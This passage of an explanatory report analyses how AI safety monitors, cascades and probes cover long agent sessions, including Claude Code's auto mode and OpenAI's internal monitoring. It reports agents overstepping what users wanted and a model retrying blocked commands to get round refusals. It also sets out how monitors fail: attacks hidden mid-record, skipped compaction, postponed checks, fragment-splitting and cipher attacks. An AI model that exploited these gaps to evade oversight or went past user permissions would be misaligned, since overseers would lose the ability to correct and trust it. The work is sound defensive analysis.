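The two tests contain different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. Scores far below 50 percent suggest that the models often failed to give a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found that many models broke the required answer format when the input was long. A training system would have to treat a reply in the wrong format as a missing score or guess what it meant.

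Across all subjects, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on longer inputs, choosing correctly 58 percent of the time at 4,000 tokens and 81 percent at 128,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model built for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens fell from 65 percent to under 1 percent. After Tang and colleagues trained that model further on long examples, its accuracy at 128,000 tokens was 74 percent. Its accuracy on long safety questions rose from 32.5 to 61.4 percent, with almost no loss on short ones. These reward models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

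There is some evidence that a reward model can judge the quality of an ordinary response from its first half. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on only the first 50 or 40 percent of each response, and their accuracy hardly changed on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Safety was not among these four qualities, though, and the harmful part of a response may come near the end.

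## Agent monitoring: what happens to long and complex sessions

An AI agent is harder to check than a single message or answer, because it works in many steps and each step may change something outside the conversation. Suppose a coding agent is investigating why a program has become slow and, at step 40, deletes a folder. This is harmless if the agent created the folder at step 12 for temporary files, but if the folder holds the only copy of last year's results, the loss may be permanent. The delete command is the same in both cases, so a monitor needs to check the earlier steps, and the agent has to wait for the result.

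### A record that grows with every step

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to a session's record. A monitor that reads the record once, after 200 steps, reads 200,000 tokens. If it rereads the record before every action, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 200,000, for a total of 20.1 million. With n steps of k tokens each, the total is kn(n + 1)/2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading.

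The illustrative monitor from earlier, which needs 30 milliseconds plus 1 millisecond for every 20 tokens, would take 80 milliseconds to check the first action and about 10 seconds to check the last. With prefix caching, the monitor processes only the newest 1,000 tokens at each check, which takes about 80 milliseconds, somewhat longer late in the session.

Caching doesn't help once the record is longer than the monitor's *context window*, the most text it can process at once. Martin and Roger (2026) note in *Classifier Context Rot* that monitors for coding agents often have to judge records of more than 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of agent monitors rarely included records longer than 100,000.

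### Checking before each action or after the session

A monitor that checks each action before it runs can stop a harmful one, but has to judge it without the agent's later actions. If the monitor instead reads the finished session, it has the full record, but any damage has already happened. Companies can use both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists asynchronous monitoring of the company's internal use of its models separately from measures that block actions, such as classifiers and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach).

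The physics experiment in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a monitor loses by judging early. Eight monitors looked for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions. They read each solution once in full and once a step at a time, where an objection to any step counted as flagging the solution. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, was 0.637 when they read the full solution and 0.614 when they read step by step. Guessing would score 0.5. The monitors missed 38 percent of faulty solutions when reading in full and 42 percent when reading step by step.

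These figures imply an average false-alarm rate of about 35 percent either way, so nearly all of the loss came from extra misses. When reading step by step, individual monitors wrongly flagged between about 3 and 82 percent of sound solutions. The faulty solutions typically had only 10 to 13 steps, and a session of several hundred steps would give a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm.

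A late check can still limit the damage if someone acts on it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Most of the delay came after the flag, so a faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

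Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In *auto mode*, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production* that human review of every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

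Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder among the exceptions. Edits skip the check partly to avoid delaying routine coding, and developers can review them later through version control. Anthropic saves time here by skipping checks on actions it considers low-risk, not on the hardest ones. But the exception depends only on the kind of action, so even a thousand-line edit skips the check. If the agent later runs a program it has written, the classifier is supposed to judge what the program does.

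The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the commands the agent is about to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page.

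Removing this text also shortens the record, which may make it easier to judge. When Anthropic gave the classifier the explanations and results as well, it did worse on a set of real incidents. But the removed text sometimes contains a fact the classifier needs. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. A completed check therefore doesn't cover the whole session, and anyone reporting a coverage figure for auto mode would have to specify which text it counts.

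The classifier first gives a one-word answer. As in a cascade, it reasons at length and decides again only if that answer is to block. In Anthropic's tests, the second decision cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. The second decision can overturn a block but can't add one, and the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

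In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up some proposed changes without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. These cases are complex because the classifier must compare an action with something said much earlier, and it got them wrong even though it had finished its check.

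An agent can also hand part of a task to a subagent, which has its own record. That record shows the main agent's instructions in place of the user's, so everything seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews all the subagent's actions when the subagent returns its results. By then the actions have taken place, so a flag only adds a warning to the results.

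### When the classifier gives no verdict

Anthropic's *Error reference* gives three reasons why the classifier may fail to reach a verdict, each with its own response.

| Reason | What Claude Code does | Does trying again help? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded | Blocks the action for now | Yes, once the load falls |
| The verdict is unreadable | Blocks the action | Usually, on the next attempt |
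| The record exceeds the classifier's context window | Asks the user or, in an unattended run, stops the run | No, because the record only grows |

Claude Code fails closed in the first two cases. The third occurs only in long sessions. If a user is present, they get an ordinary prompt to approve or deny the action. An unattended run ends because nobody can answer the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions research agents that Nuro, a self-driving company, runs overnight. If one of these agents' sessions outgrew the classifier's window, the run would end without executing an unchecked command, and Nuro's engineers would find the work unfinished the next day.

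The user can also restore the check by shortening the conversation so that the classifier can process it, but this may remove evidence. In the example of the deleted folder, if the shortened record left out step 12, the classifier would have no evidence that the agent had created the folder itself.

Long sessions can also lose the classifier's review after repeated blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval or ends an unattended run. False alarms alone could eventually reach the limit of 20, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent that would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average, so it should be rare.

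Complex commands can also trigger a prompt. Claude Code has an optional setting that restricts reading outside the working folders. Anthropic explains that when this setting is on, a command the software can't trace, such as one that changes folder more than once, triggers a prompt even if it names no outside file. According to SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, a fixed limit weakened Claude Code's rule checks on the most complex commands, and Anthropic had a fix it had not yet released to the public.

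Anthropic's documentation describes what happens in each case but not how often each case occurs, so the share of actions sent to a person because there was no verdict is unknown.

### Handing the longest sessions to people

How well a manual approval prompt protects users depends on how carefully they read it. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

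Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5 percent. If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6 percent instead of 89.0.

The study was not limited to long sessions, but testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed level. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, so the 5 percent may come from a small group.

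Suppose that sessions too long for the classifier contained 1,000 dangerous commands. At the testers' rates, people would stop between 50 and 170 of them. Manual approval is formally a handover, but for dangerous commands it would nearly fail open. An unattended run stops, so none of the commands would get through. A very long session may therefore be safer unattended than with a person approving commands.

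Real users could do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Prompts are also rare in auto mode, so its users may be less in the habit of approving them. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of requests to approve a single action but 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they do push back on some decisions. But someone who has left an agent alone for three hours may not know what it has been doing, and once the record is too long, the prompts keep coming until the user shortens it.

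Data from real use also favours auto mode, though it is weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, where mistakes are likely to be more serious.

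### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents asynchronously. In March 2026, it reported that it monitored 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic for *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that goes against what the model's makers or users intend. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the full record, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, under 0.1 percent, came mainly from bespoke or local setups.

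The missing 0.1 percent is probably not ordinary traffic. Someone who builds a custom setup may be giving an agent unusual tools or access, or may just be trying something out on a laptop. But misbehaviour would have to be far more common there than elsewhere for the missing traffic to contain much of the total. If it were ten times as common, the missing traffic would contain about 1 percent of all misbehaviour. It would have to be about a thousand times as common for that share to reach half.

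Later estimates of coverage are lower. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in July and August 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, examined the system from inside OpenAI. They had access to the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

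*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators estimated 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The March figure for internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was 99.2 percent. That figure covered only coding traffic, so the difference doesn't show that coverage had fallen. But the larger the unmonitored share, the less concentrated misbehaviour has to be there for much of it to go unmonitored. If a quarter of traffic is unmonitored, half of all misbehaviour will occur there if it is three times as common as in monitored traffic.

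The monitor also skipped *compaction* events, in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work. METR estimated that this left about 10 percent of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. Combined with the 99.2 percent, that puts coverage of Codex at about 89 percent.

This gap mostly affected long sessions, because short ones rarely need compaction. It is the clearest documented case of an agent monitor reading less of longer sessions. The reported cause was how the monitor handled compaction, not a deadline. The published findings don't show whether the skipped traffic contained more misbehaviour than the rest. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the exercise began and fixed it while the evaluators were there.

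The monitor also checked long sessions later than short ones. During the same period, it ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent that worked for six hours without stopping went unchecked until the end. An agent could have postponed the check indefinitely by continuing to act, and the evaluators couldn't determine whether any had. If OpenAI's 30 minutes start with the monitor's alert, a person might not see a harmful action from the first minute of such a run until more than six hours later. Constantin reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this.

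### Accuracy in long records

A monitor can read an entire record and still miss the harmful part. Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for its own asynchronous monitoring. When 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work preceded the record of an agent maliciously disabling a firewall, the monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as they did without the added work.

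Attacks were hardest to detect in the middle of a record. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5 percent for a monitor that didn't reason first. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. More reasoning usually helped, though not for every model and test. Long records may therefore need the slowest kind of check, and a deadline too short for reasoning would reduce detection most on those records.

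Checking more often also helped, because some checks then came soon after the attack. Reminders after each tool call improved detection of obvious attacks but not of the subtler firewall cases. Training a model on records with planted attacks made it much better at finding similar attacks but did not clearly improve detection in the firewall cases.

Auto mode's block rate, by contrast, did not fall as the testers' sessions grew longer. One likely reason is that auto mode judges an action just before it happens, when it is the newest item in the record. The classifier also reads a shortened record, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a session with 50 prompts is probably far shorter than 800,000 tokens. This steady rate is therefore weak evidence about sessions that nearly fill the classifier's window. Successors to the models that Martin and Roger tested may do better.

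Some harm leaves no sign in the record at all. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, considers an assistant that serves many customers and may show one customer another's data. If the assistant gives a plausible delivery address, a monitor can't tell from the conversation whose address it is. Xu proves that for any monitor that reads only one record,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much harmful records differ from harmless ones. It is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if a harmful record never looks like a harmless one. At 0, no monitor can do better than guessing, however much time it has.

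Monitors can also fail when the evidence is plain. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of an address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models had an average balanced accuracy of 60.9 percent. In a related test, telling the models what to look for raised the average from 58.9 to 83.8 percent. In sessions of 2 to 64 turns, two of seven monitors went from nearly perfect on the short ones to barely better than guessing on the long ones.

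Rerunning the request with the other customer's data changed can reveal a leak that isn't visible in a single record. Monitors that had both runs and a rule for comparing them reached 90 percent. But rerunning a long agent session could take hours, which is too slow for a check before each action.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's internal safeguards. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight.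 Because the examples are not public, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring skips some sessions or covers them but misses the harm.

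## Designs that spend more checking on harder inputs

Time limits tend to cut checks short on hard inputs, but many developers design systems to check those inputs more thoroughly. These systems check every input quickly, then spend more time on the doubtful ones. Doubtful inputs get more scrutiny than clear ones if the longer check has time to finish.

### How a cascade sorts inputs

The most common design of this kind is the cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a version that uses two thresholds to divide a fast monitor's scores into three ranges.

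| Fast monitor's score | What the system does | Mistakes the slow monitor can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Allows the input | Harmful inputs that go through |
| Between the thresholds | Asks a slower monitor to decide | None |
| Above the upper threshold | Blocks the input | Legitimate inputs that the system refuses |

Moving the thresholds apart reduces uncorrectable mistakes, but more inputs must wait for the slow monitor. Some cascades have only the lower threshold, so the fast monitor can allow an input but never block one. Its false alarms take time and computing power but don't cause refusals, so designers can make it very sensitive.

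Suppose such a cascade receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are harmful. The fast monitor sends 500 to the slow one, including 90 of the harmful ones. The slow monitor blocks 81 of those 90 and 4 of the 410 legitimate inputs it receives. The cascade therefore catches 81 percent of the harmful inputs. A perfect slow monitor would raise that to only 90 percent, because the other 10 harmful inputs never reach it.

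A slow monitor can also overturn a correct verdict, as the second decision in Claude Code's auto mode sometimes did. In the Gemini tests, sending more inputs to the language model reduced errors up to a point, then increased them.

### Average targets and deadlines

Suppose the fast monitor takes 20 milliseconds, the slow one takes 400, and 5 percent of inputs need both. The average check takes 20 + 0.05 × 400 = 40 milliseconds, but an individual check takes either 20 milliseconds or 420, depending on whether the input goes to the slow monitor.

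With a deadline of 100 milliseconds, the slow monitor would never finish, so the inputs that the fast monitor flagged would not get their second check. In the example with 10,000 inputs, failing open would let all 100 harmful inputs through, because the fast monitor can't block anything itself. Failing closed would stop 90 of them but refuse 410 legitimate inputs instead of 4.

An average target of 100 milliseconds, by contrast, allows designers to send 20 percent of inputs to the slow monitor, since 20 + 0.2 × 400 = 100. They can use the time saved on easy inputs to check hard ones, whereas under a deadline, the 80 milliseconds left over from one input can't be used on another. Uber's target of 100 milliseconds for 90 percent of checks falls between the two, since a cascade with these timings could meet it while sending up to 10 percent of inputs to the slow monitor.

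An operator that needs a deadline can set a longer one for the slow monitor. A limit of 500 milliseconds would leave time for both checks, and 95 percent of users would still wait only 20 milliseconds. Speeding up the slow monitor also helps, but in this example it would have to finish in 80 milliseconds, and even CoLaGuard, which Sai and colleagues designed to avoid written reasoning, takes 342 milliseconds.

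### What developers have built

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems that Anthropic built to stop people from getting AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The oldest checks prompts and replies separately. Its successor uses one larger monitor that reads each reply together with the prompt. The other two are cascades. Testers had eight forbidden questions and looked for attacks that would work on all of them. In the table, an attack is serious if it got detailed answers to more than five.

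| System | Computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply monitors | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One monitor for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The cascades cost far less than the single monitor, and testers found serious attacks on them at a similar or lower rate. The counts are too small to rank the last three systems. Part of the saving came from newer models and better software. Experts outside the main test also found attacks that worked across many questions on the cascade of two language models, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

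In that cascade, the fast monitor checks every input and costs about a third as much per check as the slow one, which checks about 10 percent of inputs. If the slow monitor costs 100 units per check, the fast one adds 33 to every input and the slow one adds an average of 10. The fast monitor therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the monitoring cost, although most of the inputs it checks are harmless. Replacing the fast language model with a probe removes nearly all of the fast monitor's cost.

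During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026, the cascade with the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the slow monitor and flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal. The final score weights the probe at 55 percent and the slow monitor at 45 percent, so a very high score from the probe can outweigh a mildly low one from the slow monitor. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic reports how much computing power the cascade uses, but not how long people waited for the slow check.

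OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that sorts conversations by topic. A fast classifier looks for content related to biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model that reasons about safety decides whether to block it. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for two of its GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna.

On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's whole cascade caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity cases. Both stages have to flag a case for it to count as caught. If each stage caught 90 percent of the cybersecurity cases that reached it, the total would be 81 percent, close to the published figure. OpenAI doesn't give a separate rate for each stage, so it is unclear how many cases the topic classifier failed to pass on.

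Google's researchers instead send an input to a language model when the probe is uncertain. Doing this for 8 percent of inputs gave fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also found a cascade that made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

Anthropic's cascade runs extra checks on inputs that look suspicious, OpenAI's on inputs about a dangerous topic, and Google's on inputs with an uncertain score. These groups only partly overlap with the hard inputs. An easy question about viruses may get a second check from OpenAI's system. A hard request that looks ordinary to the fast monitor gets no second check in any of the three.

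### How probes keep the delay small

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token. A probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The main model has already done most of the computation, so the probe doesn't need to process the text again.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example based on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A probe that uses 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, calculations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

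A probe can check any input the main model processes, so it doesn't need its own size cap. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites evidence that probes defend better than language models against attacks written in cipher. This is probably because the main model has to decode a message to answer it, and the probe can pick up the decoded meaning. However, a company can use a probe only if it has access to the main model's internal activations, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

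A check that reads the whole input with little compute can still misjudge it. Google's researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. They made long prompts by placing a request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the harmful ones similarly.

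| Monitor | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Probe the researchers selected | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Probe that takes the highest scores (20 heads) | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
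| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

Averaging fails on long inputs because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each of 100 harmful tokens scores +10, and the probe flags any average above zero. The probe flags a 1,000-token message, which averages +0.1, but misses a 900,000-token message, which averages almost −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

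The selected probe computes a weighted average for every stretch of 10 tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt has much less effect. But a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless passage that scores highly by accident. One probe that relied on the highest scores caught every long attack but flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

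The choice of probe determines whether a cascade gives long inputs more checking or less. An averaging probe would give most long attacks a low score, and those below the cascade's lower threshold would never reach the slow monitor. The researchers measured the 99 percent miss rate with a single threshold, so a threshold set below that one might send some of these attacks to the slow monitor.

The selected probe had more trouble with complex attacks than with long ones. It missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several messages, compared with 14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42 percent of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 21 percent. The language model would be most useful on these inputs, but only if the probe were uncertain enough to pass them on. The tests covered only prompts. Anthropic's probe tests included replies but cut conversations to 20,000 tokens, so they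 don't show how well its probe handles very long conversations.

### Checking text in pieces

Splitting a long text into pieces and checking them in parallel can meet a deadline without skipping any of the text. The illustrative monitor from earlier takes 230 milliseconds to check a 4,000-token message. Four processors could each check 1,000 tokens at the same time and finish in 80 milliseconds. Total processor time would rise from 230 to 320 milliseconds, because the monitor has a fixed overhead of 30 milliseconds for each piece.

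More pieces also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless piece in a thousand, and the mistakes are independent, it will flag about 10 percent of harmless texts that have 100 pieces. An operator could raise the threshold for long texts to prevent this, but the monitor would then miss more harm in them.

A monitor that checks each piece separately can miss harm spread across several. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an attacker splits a forbidden question into fragments, hides each one in a different function of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap helps when harm crosses a boundary between them, but not when the fragments are far apart.

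Anthropic checks each new part of a reply together with everything before it, using caching to keep the added compute manageable. Many attacks that split a harmful question into pieces become visible only once the model starts to reassemble it, and the monitor can then compare the reply with the prompt. The comparison also helps with coded language, such as a reply that calls dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

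Splitting and disguising text also makes the main model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 percent to 32 and 49 percent. The loss varied so much that Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

A monitor that checks a reply as it appears must also rate the beginning before the rest is written. Standard training handles this badly because the same harmless opening can lead to either a harmful or a harmless reply. If the training labels cover only whole conversations, the monitor learns to give the opening a 50 percent chance of harm. Anthropic trains its probe to concentrate on the passages that look most harmful, so it can rate the opening as harmless and change that rating later. Training also averages the score over 16 tokens at a time so that the probe doesn't react to a single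 odd word.

Even an accurate monitor of this kind can't take back text the user has already read, which is also true of Azure's asynchronous filter. Google's Model Armor drops the token caps in streaming mode, but that doesn't help if the harm is clear only from several pieces together.

### Checking while the main model works

A system can also start the monitor and the main model together and hold the reply until the check finishes. If the main model needs 500 milliseconds to produce its first words, a 420-millisecond check adds no delay. Running them one after the other would take 920 milliseconds. So a cascade that can't meet a 100-millisecond limit on checking time might still meet a 100-millisecond limit on added delay.

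This arrangement also suits long inputs, because the main model takes longer to read them, which gives the monitor more time when it needs more. This advantage shrinks if the main model has cached most of the conversation and the monitor hasn't. The operator also pays for replies that it later discards, and an agent must wait for the verdict before using any tools.

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, OpenAI adds probe-like classifiers that monitor the main model's internal activity as it generates a reply. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops showing new text while a separate check determines whether to block the reply or continue. Only these flagged replies get the extra check and the delay. The system card doesn't specify how long the pause can last or what happens if the check fails. A harmful reply that produces no warning signs in the model's activity wouldn't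 trigger a pause.

OpenAI applies a similar idea to agents that use GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. Its systems monitor for misalignment asynchronously, so the agent usually keeps working during the check. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these systems can stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action, while a task run through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI warns that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Long sessions may therefore face more interruptions than short ones, although OpenAI gives no figures. The user's review may add little protection, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

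A monitor that runs alongside an agent can fall behind. Suppose the agent takes one action per second and the monitor needs three seconds to check each one. After a minute, the agent has taken 60 actions and the monitor has checked 20. It finishes checking the sixtieth action two minutes after the agent took it. The delay keeps growing, so harm that occurs late in a long session has the most time to spread before anyone stops it.

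### Reserving capacity for slow checks

If long and short inputs share a queue, the operator can set aside some processors for the long ones so that neither kind delays the other. In a cascade, the slow monitor likewise needs its own processors.

Suppose 100 inputs arrive per second and 5 of them need the 400-millisecond check. Those checks take 5 × 0.4 = 2 seconds of processing every second, enough to keep two processors busy all the time. With three processors, the slow monitor can handle 7.5 inputs per second, which leaves some room for busy periods.

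If the share of doubtful inputs doubles to 10 percent, perhaps because of a news event or an attack, the slow monitor receives ten inputs per second, 2.5 more than it can handle. After a minute, 150 inputs are waiting, and a new one waits 20 seconds. The other 90 percent still get their verdict in 20 milliseconds, so the median latency doesn't change.

Reserving capacity for the slow monitor keeps ordinary traffic from delaying hard inputs, but hard inputs can still delay one another. An attacker who knows which inputs the fast monitor escalates could send enough of them to overload the slow one. Extra processors don't speed up a single long check unless the monitor can split it up. To keep the benefit of the slow check, the operator needs a deadline long enough for it to finish, spare processors, and a rule that doesn't simply let inputs through when the queue is full.

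### Holding back only some actions

An agent doesn't have to wait for every check. It can read a file immediately but wait for a verdict before sending a payment. If an agent takes 200 steps and each check takes 5 seconds, waiting for every check adds almost 17 minutes. If only 10 steps could do lasting damage, waiting for just those checks adds 50 seconds. With so few checks to wait for, the monitor can spend longer on each one and read the earlier steps of the session.

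Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's Codex, works roughly this way. A separate model reviews certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox and blocks those it considers unsafe. Whether a command needs review depends on where it would run, regardless of whether its effects could be undone. OpenAI tested the reviewer on six kinds of forbidden action, such as sharing private data or spending money without approval. It did somewhat worse when it was unclear whether the user had given permission, since such cases require comparing several parts of a session.

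Blocking a command works only if the agent doesn't find another way to do the same thing. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 7.3 percent of attempts, mostly by submitting a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If a reviewer wrongly allows one forbidden command in ten and its mistakes are independent, three more tries give a 27 percent chance that at least one gets through.

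Some harm also builds up through steps that each look minor. OpenAI gave an agent based on GPT-6 Astra a series of related tasks in which its permissions changed without explicit notice. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6 percent of sessions with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of sessions with ten. None led to a severe breach, but the result suggests that longer sessions can contain more of the harm that a check on a few high-risk commands may miss.

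### Routers that fail silently

All these designs need a *router*, a component that selects which inputs get the longer check. In a cascade, the fast monitor is the router, and its most serious error is classifying a hard input as easy. The log then records a quick, completed check, just as it does for a harmless input.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, measured this kind of mistake outside safety monitoring, in an agent that answers questions about a database. For familiar questions, a router skips the usual reasoning and fills in a ready-made query. Unfamiliar questions should go to a reasoning model.

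When the researchers reworded familiar questions, the router accepted 39 and got one wrong, a rate of 2.6 percent. They then wrote 80 questions close to the limits of what the ready-made queries could answer. The router accepted 50 of these and got 13 wrong, or 26 percent. The samples are small, and the researchers made the second set difficult on purpose, so 26 percent isn't an estimate for normal use. But the router made far more mistakes on the questions where reasoning would have helped most.

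The mistakes were hard to notice. For a question about how many "product-category support tickets" staff had resolved, the router chose the right query but searched for the category "product-category" instead of "product". The system answered 0 instead of 19, without crashing or showing an error.

Weber and Taneja designed a separate test to catch faulty shortcuts before use, but it could not have detected 11 of the 13 mistakes at any setting, because it compares the steps the system takes and the kinds of values it uses but not the values themselves. A safety team that checks only whether every input received a verdict would similarly miss inputs that wrongly skipped the slow monitor, since those inputs still have a verdict.

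Another of their routers, which decides whether to look up documents before answering, has no way to pass a question on, and it never did so in 30,240 decisions. It calculates a confidence score, but no other part of the system uses it. When its output is unreadable, it picks a default route. Training reduced its overall error rate from 38 to 24 percent, but that improvement masked a rise from zero to 7 percent in a more serious error, answering without documents when it needed them. The rise is within the variation between repeated runs, though it occurred in all six.

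One of the simpler routers they tested matched words in a question against descriptions of the ready-made queries. It gave higher scores to questions that none of the queries could answer, because those questions were longer. A safety router with the same flaw would give its highest confidence scores to some of the inputs it should pass on for further checking.

A router's default decision also matters when an input is so long that it prevents any response. Google's researchers used an automated search to find attacks on their monitors, and the search sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. The scoring rule counted a missing response as a successful attack, so the search had learned to cause crashes. The researchers changed the rule to count it as a failed attack. A router that allows an input whenever it gets no score would also reward real attackers for causing crashes.

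Weber and Taneja acknowledge that nothing checks their router's decisions to skip reasoning. They suggest testing the router on examples it hasn't seen, sending the reasoning model any case where the router's confidence is low, and also sending it a sample of the skipped cases, especially those near the decision boundary. They have not tested any of these remedies.

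## How to measure coverage by difficulty

A system can finish 98.5 percent of its checks overall but only 40 percent of those on hard requests, as in the three-band example. To find such a gap, an evaluator has to compute *conditional coverage*, the coverage at each level of difficulty. Here, the term covers only whether checks finish, not whether their verdicts are right. In conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one, it means that the set contains the right answer as often as promised for every kind of input.

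The evaluator sorts inputs into difficulty bands, records what happened to each one, tests the monitor under realistic load, and examines a sample of the inputs that went unchecked. An operator can do all of this with its own traffic. Outsiders can usually run only the load test, so they may have to rely on upper and lower bounds for the rest.

### Choosing the difficulty bands

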